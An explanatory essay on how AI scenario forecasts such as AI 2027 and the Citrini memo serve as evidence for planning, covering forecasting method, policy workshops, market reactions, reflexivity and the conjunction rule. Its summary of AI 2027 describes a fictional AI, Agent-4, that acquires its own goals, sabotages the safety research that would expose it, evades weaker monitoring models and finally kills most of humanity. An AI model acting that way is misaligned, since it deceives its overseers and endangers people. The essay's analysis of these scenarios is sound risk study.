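# AI scenario forecasts as evidence for planning

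## What is an AI scenario forecast?

An AI scenario forecast is a detailed story about the future of artificial intelligence, with dates for its events, that its authors offer as a prediction or as close to one as they can get. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research organisation, published online on 3 April 2025. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had worked on AI governance at OpenAI. His co-authors were Eli Lifland, a competitive forecaster; Thomas Larsen, who had founded the Center for AI Policy; Romeo Dean, then a student at Harvard; and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging.

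The *AI 2027* team wrote the period up to mid-2025, asked what would happen next, wrote the following period, and continued until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the text and started again. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants act out a crisis in assigned roles, and on comments from more than 100 people. Kokotajlo told the journalist Jasmine Sun, in jasmi.news' *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, that when the team reached the strangest parts of 2027, they would stop, run several war games, and take ideas from them.

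The plot, condensed in the AI Futures Project's *Summary*, follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. In 2025 companies sell AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. The agents impress in demonstrations but often fail in use. By early 2026 OpenBrain's models are making its work on better algorithms 50% faster. China, short of chips, concentrates its computing power in one zone, and early in 2027 it steals the weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system) of OpenBrain's best model. During 2027 AI systems take over first the coding and then the rest of AI research, each generation helping to build a better one, until they are superintelligent, meaning much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. One of them, Agent-4, acquires goals of its own and sabotages the research that would expose it. Safety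 researchers assemble alarming but inconclusive evidence, and a whistleblower leaks their memo to the *New York Times*. A committee of company executives and government officials must then decide whether to slow down while DeepCent is two months behind.

The scenario has two endings from this point. In the race ending, the committee continues development, Agent-4 builds a successor loyal to Agent-4, and the US government installs the new system throughout the military and the administration. Robots build more robots, and in 2030, when the AI no longer depends on people, it kills nearly all of them with a bioweapon. In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess. OpenBrain brings in outside researchers, switches to models whose reasoning humans can read, and eventually builds a superintelligence that serves a small committee. The members of that committee happen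 to use their power in a way that is largely good for the world.

On the front page of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote, "Our goal is predictive accuracy," and added that the scenario was not a recommendation. In the project's *Footnotes* to the story, they denied mixing prediction with advocacy in the hope of a self-fulfilling prophecy, and said they hoped the events would not happen. In a box in the text, they wrote that they preferred slowing down to racing, but did not endorse many of the choices that follow in the happier branch. They did want readers, and Lifland said in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, that scenarios suit a wide audience because people read them to the end.

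The title *AI 2027* caused confusion about when its authors expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI able to do what human professionals can. On 22 November 2025 they added a note to the front page explaining that they did not know when AGI would arrive. At publication, 2027 had been their modal year, the single most likely one, but their median years, by which they thought arrival as likely as not, were somewhat later. They had hedged from the start, though less prominently. Alexander subtitled *Introducing AI 2027*, his Astral Codex Ten post announcing the project, "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". Several newspapers still reported that the team had been confident of 2027, a reading that the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* rejects.

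It is not obvious what "predictive accuracy" means for a story this detailed. Lifland told AXRP that the team wanted the scenario to be as plausible as possible at its level of detail. On the large questions, such as whether the AI turns against its makers and how far the government steps in, they wrote what they thought most likely. For the rest, they had to pick something. He recalled giving a probability of perhaps 10% or 20% to the particular goals the AI ends up with in the story, and any other specific answer would also have been unlikely.

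Scenario writers also can't simply choose the most likely event at each step, because the resulting story would be too calm. Lifland gave the example of something extraordinary that has a 3% chance of happening in any given month. A writer who always picks the most likely event will never include it, but if the months are independent, the chance of at least one such event in two years is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52%. Lifland thought that *AI 2027* was probably still too calm.

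### Neighbouring kinds of writing about the future

A probability forecast gives the chance of an event that someone can later judge to have happened or not. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), published alongside the story, gives the chances that AI systems able to outdo human programmers would arrive by various dates. These probabilities are degrees of belief, since nobody can run the year 2027 a thousand times and count the results. A forecaster who gives an event a 20% chance should regard a bet on it at odds of four to one against as fair.

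Lifland and Jurkovic also assumed that no large catastrophe, deliberate slowdown or serious supply disruption would occur. Their figures are therefore conditional probabilities, which give the probability of an outcome A if a condition B holds. The formula is P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B). This is the share of the futures with B, weighted by how likely each is, in which A also holds.

Scenario forecasts also rest on conditional judgements, but mostly without stated probabilities. Kokotajlo set out the method in *What 2026 looks like*, an earlier and shorter scenario from 2021: write a history of 2022, condition on it, write a history of 2023, and repeat. The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* is conditional in a further sense, because Lifland described it as an attempt to show what success would look like if it occurred. A probability forecast that gives an event 20% also gives 80% to the event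 not happening, whereas a scenario describes one path and leaves the others mostly undescribed. A scenario can still contain checkable predictions. The footnotes to *AI 2027*, for instance, include predicted scores for mid-2025 on named tests of AI ability.

Scenario planning tests plans against several contrasting futures, usually without saying how likely each is. *The future of AI*, by the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, offers five scenarios, ranging from a new "AI winter", in which progress stalls, to an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves. The narratives proceed year by year and have multiple endings, so they can read like *AI 2027*, but their purpose is different. The Centre wants policymakers to test their policies against all five scenarios and keep those that hold up, and it does not present any of the scenarios as its prediction.

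A prescriptive scenario describes what people should do and what would follow. One example is *AI 2040*, which Kokotajlo's team at the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. The team calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction", but such a recommendation still depends on the factual claim that the plan is feasible enough to be worth attempting.

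Critics most often compare AI scenario forecasts to speculative fiction. Sun mentions two who compared *AI 2027* with *The Ministry for the Future*, Kim Stanley Robinson's novel about climate change. When she put it to Kokotajlo that his work was "just sci-fi", he answered that it had a different aim. He said that most fiction exists to entertain or to prove a point, and is dangerous to learn from because its writers are not trying to represent reality correctly, whereas he was trying to guess what would happen. He had seen both approaches at a writing workshop some years before, where some participants wrote dated timelines and others wrote a day in the life of a character in 2035. He also cited his team's work on accuracy, which he estimated had taken five people more than half a year of full-time work.

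A scenario forecast differs from a novel in intention and method, but a reader cannot see either on the page. Alexander's rewriting makes the difference harder to see because it gave a forecast the pace of a thriller. A reader can, however, check whether a forecast gives dates and quantities, and whether the reasoning behind them is published. *AI 2027* does better than a novel on both counts. A sincere forecast can still be inaccurate, and Kokotajlo and colleagues conceded in the original foreword that "much of this is guesswork".

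### Four things a scenario may be said to show

People who cite a scenario in an argument may be claiming that the events it describes are likely, that those events are possible and coherent, that some plan would fail if they happened, or that readers should care. These claims need different evidence, but people often treat support for one as support for another.

*AI 2027* mainly makes a claim about likelihood. Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, told jasmi.news that the probability of "literally this scenario" is "extremely small", but that he expected events to broadly resemble the story. The claim is therefore about a trajectory, meaning a class of futures that share the features that matter for a decision, and anyone who makes it has to say where the class ends. "AI speeds up AI research considerably" describes a much wider class than "AI takes over AI research, far surpasses humans within a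 year and turns on them", so evidence for the first is only partial evidence for the second.

Once someone has defined which futures belong to the class, ordinary forecasting evidence applies. Steady trends in computing power and test results count in favour of the class, as do early milestones that arrive on time and agreement among forecasters with good records. Missed milestones count against it, as does any good reason to doubt a step that the whole class depends on. One such reason would be a finding that excellent AI programmers barely speed up research because experiments take as long as ever. The narrative adds little to this evidence. AI 2027 largely extends existing trends up to the end of 2026, but says that progress in 2027 could plausibly be up to about five times slower or faster than it depicts.

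It is easier to show that an outcome is possible. One coherent story is enough to answer someone who says AI has no way to take power. Lifland gave this as one motive for the project, because people talked about AI takeover without working out what it would look like. Each event in the story needs an adequate cause, companies and officials must act as people in their positions plausibly would, and the quantities must add up. The story fails if any step is impossible, and it is weaker if a step is missing. Kokotajlo applied these standards when his team ran a scenario contest. He marked down an entry in which life stays normal until a superintelligence suddenly breaks out of its data centre, and another in which a speech by the Pope leads to something like global governance.

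Coherent stories are easy to write, even about futures that cannot both happen, as the two endings of *AI 2027* are meant to be. A failed attempt to write a story is sometimes more informative. Lifland's team tried for a while to write a good ending for a world in which a pause of two or three months is too short to solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. They could not find one that seemed realistic, because the international politics it required were too hard to believe. Their failure is some evidence that there are few safe routes, though it may also reflect the limits of a small group of writers.

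A scenario can also serve as a test case for a plan. Suppose a company plans to have its older, better-understood AI systems monitor its newest one. OpenBrain does this in *AI 2027*. Copies of Agent-3 check every line of code that Agent-4 writes, but Agent-4 is much smarter than its monitors and by then also runs the company's cybersecurity. Even an unlikely story can test the plan, as long as planners cannot rule it out and the plan fails through a weakness that would matter in many other futures too. If the plan fails only because the writer decided that it should, planners learn nothing about it. Experiments in which weaker systems reliably caught stronger ones misbehaving would be a good reply to this story.

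The same exercise can also show how a plan that had looked hopeless might work. In one of the team's war games, the players had their AI systems design reliable lie detectors. This made a treaty between the United States and China credible, because each side could question the other's leaders every day about cheating. The proposal depends on whether such detectors are possible.

The claim that readers should care is partly a claim about values. Lifland hoped that danger would feel "more pressing or real" in a scenario than in an abstract argument. Rodriguez and Cox, who made a programme about the team's later work, say that millions of people have read *AI 2027*, including the US vice president, JD Vance. The size of its readership is not evidence of the size of the risk. Readers have reason to care if the outcome would be very bad, if the combined probability of the futures that lead to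 it is more than negligible, and if somebody could do something about it. A critic can dispute any of these conditions without disputing any of the events in the scenario.

### The dispute

Supporters and critics of *AI 2027* disagree about whether it should affect what governments and companies do now, though both think the story will not happen as written.

The argument for letting a scenario forecast influence plans usually relies on expected value, the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A 2% chance of losing 1,000 lives is an expected loss of 20 lives, so a cheap precaution may be worth taking even though the loss will probably never occur. On this reasoning, the total probability of the harm by every route matters much more than the exact story, and one worked example may help people see the routes. Kokotajlo compares keeping quiet about the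 danger to sitting on a bus that is heading for a cliff and telling the other passengers not to mention the cliff in case the driver accelerates.

Sun raised the objection that each further step makes a story less likely, so that by 2027 the scenario is very improbable, while its confident telling creates an illusion of certainty and may draw people to the wrong problems. She also cites critics who object that the scenario hides how much influence people still have, and that it uses its authors' credentials to make doom seem inevitable. Kokotajlo himself worries that AI companies will quote *AI 2027* to investors, or cite its account of a race with China as a reason to cut corners on safety. But he thinks they would have found another excuse, and that the benefits of public attention are worth the risk.

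Much of this disagreement is about whether anyone can put a usable probability on the wider course of events, and how much governments and companies would give up by preparing for it. Readers cannot answer either question from the story.

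## Who has used AI scenarios as evidence, and for what?

Officials, policy researchers and investors have cited AI scenarios or acted on them, although nobody has settled how likely the scenarios are. These uses range from a remark in a podcast interview to a day of selling on Wall Street.

### Officials who read *AI 2027*

Vice President Vance is the most prominent official reported to have read *AI 2027*. The *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat interviewed him in Rome in May 2025, about seven weeks after the scenario came out, for the podcast episode *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies* (Douthat, 2025). Douthat asked about AI's effects on society, among many other subjects. Six days before that episode appeared, he had interviewed Kokotajlo on the same podcast in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025). The Irish Examiner's *AI expert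 delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that Vance "appeared to reference AI 2027" in a May interview. In July 2026, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported without qualification that he had read it.

These reports establish that the scenario reached him, but showing that a scenario changed a decision takes much more evidence. Suppose an official reads *AI 2027* in April and in June orders a contingency plan for the theft of model weights. The scenario may have prompted the order, but so may an intelligence briefing or a draft the official's staff had begun in January. The case that the scenario influenced the order would be stronger if the order cited it, or if the official had turned down a similar plan before reading it. A law or budget that cited a scenario as its justification would be even stronger evidence.

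An official who takes *AI 2027* seriously could draw opposite lessons from it. The story gives reasons to slow down, but it also describes a Chinese company two months behind an American one, which could be read as a reason to speed up.

### Policy exercises

On 26 March 2025, eight days before *AI 2027* appeared, about 30 people met in Ottawa for a day to work on AI scenarios. They included security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from the AI industry. The hosts were the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, and the Privy Council Office, the department that serves Canada's prime minister and cabinet. Cass-Beggs and da Mota published the results for CIGI in 2026 as *AI National Security Scenarios*.

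Cass-Beggs and da Mota started from three uncertainties about AI in 2030. Capabilities could follow any of five paths, from a stall to superintelligence. People might or might not be able to control the systems reliably. There might be many leading developers, two or three, or only one. That makes 5 × 2 × 3 = 30 combinations, from which they chose five.

| Scenario for 2030 | Main danger | Suggested response |
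|---|---|---|
| AI stalls near its present level | Misuse | Promote adoption, strengthen cyber defences |
| Advanced AI, short of AGI | People gradually lose their role in decisions | Manage disruption, coordinate regulation |
| Two or more controllable superintelligences | Extremely fast AI-driven war | Cooperate to reduce the risk of conflict |
| One controllable superintelligence | Global tyranny | Cooperate so that it serves humanity |
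| Superintelligence that nobody can control | Human extinction | Cooperate to prevent its development |

Superintelligence arrives in three of the five scenarios, but that proportion is not an estimate of its probability. Cass-Beggs and da Mota deliberately favoured extreme cases because these are harder to handle and usually get less attention. They considered a stall unlikely and included it to mark one end of the range. They also thought humans were highly unlikely to control a superintelligence that arrives soon, but included two scenarios in which they do because some companies and policymakers hope for this.

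Cass-Beggs and da Mota's main recommendation was that governments should act immediately. Their argument for it relies mostly on evidence from outside the scenarios. They cited the rate of progress, the money going into AI and the stated views of credible experts as reasons to think AGI or superintelligence possible within five years, and argued that even a 5% chance would make it irresponsible for governments to have no plans. They chose 5% as a hypothetical figure to show that the argument holds even at a low probability. The scenarios helped with deciding what the plans should cover.

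The argument also supports some measures better than others. Writing a contingency plan takes little effort. Workshop participants also proposed that governments prevent anyone in the world from developing AGI or superintelligence until a legitimate process finds the risk tolerable. That would be a far greater burden, so a probability high enough to justify writing the plan might be too low to justify the ban.

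Other advisers have since cited the workshop as evidence. The Network for Strategic Analysis' *What security benefits or risks should the Government of Canada consider* says the exercise "concluded governments must prepare now for human-level or superhuman systems within five years". Cass-Beggs and da Mota had written only that such systems were possible, within a range of outcomes that also included a stall, and had warned that their text did not necessarily reflect the views of all participants or their organisations. Without those qualifications, a reader could easily mistake a think tank's recommendation for a finding by the Canadian government.

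Staff from Policy Horizons Canada, the Canadian government's foresight unit, led two of the discussion groups in Ottawa. The unit's *Foresight on AI* (2026) presents four scenarios "not as predictions, but as tools" for questioning assumptions.

Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) had similar aims when they wrote the Centre for Future Generations' five scenarios in *Advanced AI*. They consulted experts, listed the possible outcomes of each uncertain factor, and looked for combinations that made sense together. The scenarios differ mainly in whether AI research by AI systems leads to rapid progress and whether one developer dominates. Each scenario has two endings.

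The scenario in which progress stalls shows how a planner might use the pair of endings. In 2027 a company stakes its future on one last, very large training run. In the first ending, the run disappoints, investors leave, and cheap open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, spread the benefits of AI widely. In the second, the run succeeds, and a rival matches it with an open-weight model. European governments decline to restrict such models because their public services rely on them. Outsiders then strip out the safeguards, and a wave of automated hacking follows. A government that intends to run its services on open-weight models can test its plan against both endings. The plan does well in the first but fails in the second without much better cyber defences. The Centre for Future Generations drew much the same lesson, that open-weight models help prevent a concentration of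 power but need strong defences against misuse.

The Centre also drew a stronger conclusion, that AI futures without disruption are unlikely. It based this on its view that existing systems can already do enough to transform society, and a critic would have to answer that with evidence about how quickly people adopt those systems. The five stories cannot support a claim about likelihood, because the writers chose them partly to provoke thought.

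### The Citrini memo and the stock market

On 22 February 2026, Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", a scenario that its founder, James van Geelen, developed with the technology investor Alap Shah. It is written as a memo from June 2028. Lichtenberg (2026) summarises the plot in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*. AI agents replace software engineers, financial advisers and middle managers, and companies spend the savings on more AI, which leads to more layoffs. People who lose well-paid jobs buy less and default on their mortgages, and software companies default on their debts. US unemployment reaches 10.2%, and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, falls 38%.

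Citrini called the memo "a scenario, not a prediction" in its preface, which OODA Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* reproduces. The stated purpose was to model a neglected possibility and better prepare readers for unlikely but severe losses. The memo is therefore not a scenario forecast, although it has dates and figures like one. It also differs from typical scenario planning because it presents only one future.

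On Monday the S&P 500 fell 1%. The Financial Express' *Who is Alap Shah?* reports that a fund that holds software shares fell 4.8%. Shares of several companies named in the memo, including Uber, DoorDash, Visa and Mastercard, also fell.

Journalists disagreed about how much of the decline the memo had caused. City AM's *Citrini Research report rattles markets as AI fears deepen tech sell-off* opens by blaming the memo for a sharp sell-off, but later adds that it was not the only cause. A Bloomberg report, which ThinkAdvisor ran in full as *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026), said that the dip "may have been the first partly caused by a self-published work of fiction". Rennison's *Bleak research report stokes AI debate on Wall Street* (*New York Times*, 2026) said only that people had cited the memo as one factor in a modest decline, and reported that the index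 rose 0.8% on Tuesday.

Rennison's wording fits the evidence best. On the same Monday, the AI company Anthropic announced a tool for working with COBOL, an old programming language that banks still use. Shares in IBM, which sells the computers that run much of this code, fell 13.2%, their largest one-day drop since 2000. heise online's *Nervous stock markets* points out that IBM does not appear in the memo. Investors were also reacting to new American tariffs, and software shares had been falling for months.

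The falls in the share prices of companies that Citrini did name are better evidence that the memo had an effect. Delivery companies lost value on the first trading day after the memo described the end of their business, and news about COBOL does not obviously explain that. A firmer test would compare the named companies with similar ones that the memo left out.

Even if the memo moved those prices, the sellers may not have believed it. Suppose a company would be worth 60% less if the story came true, and its shares fall 5%. If the whole fall happened because investors found the story more likely, they would have raised its probability by about eight percentage points (5 ÷ 60 ≈ 0.083). That is a lot for a text that Deutsche Bank strategist Jim Reid thought relied more on narrative and emotion than on hard evidence. Citi analyst Heath Terry told Bloomberg that few investors held strong convictions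 about AI, so one doomsday scenario was enough to scare some of them into selling. An investor who expects others to be scared also has a reason to sell first, whatever they think of the story.

Van Geelen and Shah both said they had not expected such a large reaction. Shah told Bloomberg that he had wanted to "galvanize folks a little bit", and he used the attention to suggest that governments tax windfall gains from AI. He expected milder effects than the scenario described. He predicted that AI could cut white-collar employment by 5% over 18 months, and said the software business would not "erode overnight".

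Few AI scenarios have drawn public responses from officials so quickly. Pierre Yared, the acting chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, dismissed the memo as "science fiction". Christopher Waller, a governor of the Federal Reserve, said he had not read it deeply but did not expect AI to cause a rapid rise in unemployment. Both men treated the memo as a prediction and rejected it, despite the disclaimer at the top.

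The most detailed reply came from Frank Flight at Citadel Securities, a large trading firm. He pointed out that job advertisements for software engineers had risen 11% in a year, and that surveys showed little change in how many people used AI at work every day. This is evidence against the view that the collapse had already begun, but much weaker evidence about 2028. Flight also raised two economic objections. He argued that replacing office workers on that scale would take far more computing power, and that as demand drove up its price, people would become the cheaper option for some tasks. The memo's spiral also depends on the owners of AI leaving their profits unspent. If they spend or invest the money, or governments tax it, it returns to the economy. These two objections apply to the mechanism itself, so they would matter even to a reader who wanted the memo only as an account of what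 could happen.

The objections to Citrini's scenario don't rule out a milder version, in which workers do badly for decades without a total collapse in spending. The technology analyst Paul Kedrosky pointed to the "Engels' pause" in early industrial Britain, when output per person rose while wages stagnated.

The Kent Clark Center's *A New Kind of AI Worry* reports a more careful use of the memo, to prompt a conditional question. The Center asked finance economists whether an AI-driven productivity boom in services, if one came within five years, would substantially reduce the current stock market value of firms with many white-collar employees. With answers weighted by confidence, 61% were uncertain, 10% agreed and 29% disagreed or strongly disagreed. Anil Kashyap, one of those surveyed, objected that Citrini depicted large organisations changing far faster than they plausibly could.

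### Forecasts that change what they predict

If governments taxed AI profits because of Shah's memo, and used the money to support people who lost their jobs, the crisis he described would become less likely. This effect of a forecast on what it predicts is called reflexivity. It can also make a forecast come true, as when a rumour that a bank will fail leads its customers to withdraw their money.

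Reflexivity makes it harder to publish an accurate probability, because the forecast can change the outcome. Suppose a disaster has a 30% chance if nobody publishes a forecast, and each percentage point in a published forecast prompts precautions that lower the chance by a quarter of a point. Publishing 30% lowers the chance to 22.5%, so the forecast is now too high. A forecast of q% stays correct after publication only if q = 30 − q/4, which gives q = 24. For AI, nobody knows how large the response would be, or even whether it would lower or raise the chance of disaster.

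It also gives forecasters an excuse when a predicted disaster fails to happen, because they can say that the warning worked. To support that claim, they would need to show that somebody took precautions because of the warning and that the precautions made a difference. The same evidence is needed to show that a scenario changed a decision.

The Citrini memo described a fall in share prices, and real prices fell after people read it, but the memo was not self-fulfilling in any strong sense. In its scenario, prices collapse because workers have lost their incomes. The real fall could have brought that about only by causing layoffs, perhaps by pushing nervous software companies to replace staff with AI. That is unlikely, because the fall lasted one day and the index recovered most of it the next.

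Moore's Law is the usual example of a self-fulfilling forecast in technology. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chipmaker Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling about every year, and predicted that this would continue for another ten years. In 1975 he changed the interval to two years. Chipmakers came to treat the prediction as a timetable. A company that expected its rivals to keep to it had to aim for the same or lose its customers. Equipment suppliers needed years to develop a new machine, so they began work on tools for chips that nobody could yet make. Software companies wrote programs for the faster computers they expected, which gave people a reason to buy the next chips, and those sales paid for further research. From the 1990s the industry also published shared roadmaps of the problems engineers had to solve to stay on schedule. Each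 time the chips arrived roughly when expected, everyone had more reason to trust the next date.

Moore's forecast held for decades only because engineers could keep making transistors smaller and cheaper. Progress slowed when that became difficult, even though the industry wanted the forecast to hold. No one can observe how fast chips would have improved without Moore's prediction, but a credible date plausibly helped companies coordinate their investment where progress was already possible. A widely believed date for AGI could have a similar effect, by persuading investors to pay for the data centres that would help to meet it.

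Critics of AI scenarios also worry about war and rivalry, because stories of an AI race may encourage countries to race. To see how this could happen, consider a simple game in which two countries each choose whether to hold back on dangerous AI or race ahead. The numbers are invented for illustration and represent the value of each outcome to one of the countries.

| | The other holds back | The other races |
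|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 4 | 0 |
| **Race** | 3 | 2 |

Both countries do best if both hold back, but a country that holds back alone gets the worst result. If p is the probability that the other side holds back, then holding back is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p). Holding back is better only when p is above two thirds, so a story about a determined rival that lowers p from 70% to 60% is enough to make racing the better choice. The other country sees its rival racing, lowers its own estimate, and begins to race too. Each country's racing is then good evidence for the other's fear, which may have had little basis at the start.

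Defenders of *AI 2027* can reply that the story also changes the numbers in the bottom row. In its race ending, the AI kills nearly everyone, including the race's winners. If a reader concludes that racing is worth only 1 whatever the other side does, holding back becomes the better choice once p exceeds one quarter. The rivalry also predates the scenario. The United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in 2022, and the officials in Ottawa were discussing competing superintelligences before *AI 2027* was published. This supports Kokotajlo's view that companies looking for an excuse to hurry would have found one anyway.

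That history shows that the idea of a race predates *AI 2027*, but the scenario could still have strengthened it. Its effect on a reader probably depends on which parts they believe. Readers are familiar with espionage and rivalry between great powers, but not with an AI that deceives its makers and seizes power. A reader who accepts the first half of the story and doubts the second will end up with a lower p and the old numbers in the bottom row, which is the worst combination.

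The AI Futures Project's prescriptive scenario, *AI 2040*, could push p in the other direction. Its proposals include slower research, mandatory transparency for AI companies, and a wider spread of power across companies and countries, according to Axios. The American and Chinese governments would also verify their deal to delay superintelligence, according to Rodriguez and Cox. In the game, verification matters more than the story because it would give each country a reason to expect restraint even if they had not read the same scenario.

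## How probable can a detailed scenario be?

A scenario can be no more probable than its least likely event. If it needs a theft of model weights that has a 30% chance of happening, the whole scenario has at most a 30% chance, however convincing the rest is. This limit is called the conjunction rule. Fallacy Files' *The Conjunction Fallacy* explains that a conjunction, a claim that several things all happen, can be true only if every part of it is true. People still sometimes rate a conjunction as more probable than one of its parts, particularly when the parts fit together well.

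### Multiplying the steps

A detailed scenario is usually much less probable than its least likely step, so it can be improbable even when every step is likely. Suppose a scenario has ten steps, each with an 80% chance of happening, and the steps are independent, meaning that whether one happens doesn't affect the chance of another. The chance that all ten happen is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. With twenty such steps, it is about 1%.

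The steps in a scenario are rarely independent, though. In *AI 2027*, AIs that are good at programming speed up AI research, faster research produces better AI, and better AI worries governments. Most of these steps are more likely if AI research is easy to automate, so they tend to happen or fail together.

Suppose our world is equally likely to be fast or slow. Each step has a 95% chance in the fast world and a 65% chance in the slow one, so the average for each step is still 80%. The whole ten-step story has a 60% chance in the fast world (0.95¹⁰) and a 1% chance in the slow one (0.65¹⁰). The average of the two is about 31%, nearly three times the earlier answer.

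The difference arises because each step that happens is evidence that we live in the fast world, which makes the next step more likely.

| Steps that have happened | Chance that the world is fast | Chance of the next step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 80% |
| 3 | 76% | 88% |
| 6 | 91% | 92% |
| 9 | 97% | 94% |

One step can also make another less likely. In the AI Futures Project's notes to *AI 2027*, OpenBrain responds to the theft of one model by closing many of its data centres' fast internet connections, which makes a second theft much harder. A story with two thefts would therefore be less likely than multiplying their separate chances would imply. If we know only that each of ten steps has an 80% chance, the whole story could have any probability from zero to 80%.

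### The multiple-stage dispute

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the AI safety nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks that people who multiply the probabilities of many stages usually get an answer that is far too low. He calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. One of his examples is the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the 2016 Republican presidential nomination. Giving each stage a 50% chance would have put Trump's overall chance below 2%, but he won the nomination. Yudkowsky's other example is the programmer Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them, would work. Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) quotes Yudkowsky's objections and answers them.

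Yudkowsky's main objection is that people multiply the wrong probabilities. The correct formula for three events is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B),

so the chance of each stage has to assume that all the earlier ones have happened. A forecaster who kept giving 80% to every step in the two-world example would get 11% when the right answer is 31%. Yudkowsky added that even people who know the formula adjust too little, because imagining that Trump has won four stages changes their minds less than watching him do it.

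Kaufman agreed with the formula and said he had used it. For example, he gave little weight to the possibility that running a computer simulation of a frozen person's brain might be too expensive, because a society advanced enough to make such simulations would probably have very cheap computers. But he accepted that it is hard to adjust fully, and thought this a reason to take such estimates less seriously.

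The adjustment is probably hardest for a sceptic who multiplies the probabilities of the stages to rebut someone else's forecast. If the first three stages happen and surprise the sceptic but not the forecaster, the forecaster probably understands something the sceptic does not. The sceptic should then move towards the forecaster's view of the fourth stage, even without knowing what the forecaster understands.

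Yudkowsky also objected that there may be several ways to reach a stage. *AI 2027* has China steal the weights of an American model, but Chinese companies might build an equally good one themselves. A critic who gives the theft a 50% chance and therefore halves the probability of an AI race has treated an optional step as a necessary one. Kaufman replied that cryonics had only one serious route. The main alternative, reviving the frozen body, had less than a 0.1% chance in his view, so leaving it out made almost no difference. Whether a scenario has important alternative routes depends on the subject, so a general rule against multiplying stages can't settle it.

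The last objection is that people avoid extreme probabilities, so a sceptic can make almost anything look unlikely by listing more stages. If somebody divides a step with an 80% chance into four parts, the parts must average about 95% each to keep the total at 80%. If readers give each part a cautious-sounding 90%, the total falls to 66% without any new evidence. Kaufman admitted that his first attempt had a related fault, which he later corrected: its various "other" ways to fail added up to 75%. He also said he was not a motivated sceptic, because he had wanted cryonics to work and had decided in advance what probability would persuade him to sign up.

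People who want a disaster to look likely can list many routes to it, each of which readers may overestimate. If readers give each of twenty independent routes a 5% chance, the chance of at least one happening is 64%. If the true figure for each route is 1%, the total is 18%. The routes may also share a requirement. If all twenty need a hostile superintelligence, and there is a 10% chance that one will exist, the chance of catastrophe by any of them can't exceed 10%.

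Kaufman also defended staged estimates by pointing to businesses, which routinely estimate what share of people will pass through each stage on the way to a purchase. He thought they did much better this way than by guessing the final figure. But a business can count customers at every stage, whereas nobody has observed the later stages of *AI 2027*. For AI, stages are more useful for finding where people disagree. Two people who put the chance of an AI takeover at 2% and 40% may find that they disagree only about whether a warning would make governments act.

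### The most likely year and the median year

A scenario's date raises a separate problem, because the most likely year for an event can be much earlier than the year by which it will probably have happened. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 12% in 2029, 10% in 2030 and 43% later, with no later year above 10%. The most likely year is 2027, even though the forecaster gives an 80% chance that AGI will not arrive that year. The median year is 2030, because the cumulative probability is 47% by the end of 2029 and 57% by the end of 2030.

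Forecasts of new technology often have a lopsided shape, because an invention can arrive only a little earlier than expected but may arrive decades late. In a note to *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project described the scenario as "something like our mode" and said that the co-authors disagreed somewhat about dates.

In a commentary on *AI 2027*, MIRI researcher Max Harms explained the gap between the two dates by pointing out that the story is unrealistically smooth. Real events would include shocks such as heavy tariffs on chips, a war over Taiwan, harsh new laws or the discovery that an important chief executive is a criminal. A hardware breakthrough could speed things up, but he thought bad surprises could cause much more delay than good ones could save. Adding any particular shock would make the story less probable, since each is unlikely, but leaving them all out makes events move too fast.

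A hypothetical project has ten steps of three months each, and each step has an independent 10% chance of a setback that adds a year. The chance that the project has no setbacks and finishes in 30 months is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. A story in which the only setback comes at, say, the fourth step has a chance of about 4%. The story with no setbacks is nine times as likely, and a writer who wants the most likely single story should choose it. But there is a 65% chance of at least one setback, and the median finishing time is 42 months.

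*AI 2027* assumes that other crises will occur. In the scenario, AI becomes the US administration's second priority, and a note explains that the first is whatever crisis is happening at the time, perhaps an arms build-up around Taiwan or a new war in the Middle East. That crisis competes for officials' attention but does not delay AI research.

Harms thought that in the most likely single story, humans lost control at the end of 2027, but that the median date was around 2030 or 2031. He predicted that people would later call the scenario too fast, and wished it carried a more prominent warning about this. He otherwise admired the scenario and found the race ending the only realistic one.

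A missed date is still evidence, but how much a forecast should change depends on how much probability the forecaster had put on that date. If 2027 passes without AGI, the forecaster above is left with the 80% assigned to later years. Rescaling that 80% to 100% raises the share for the years after 2030 from 43% to 54%, so the median moves beyond 2030. The chance that AGI will eventually arrive need not change much.

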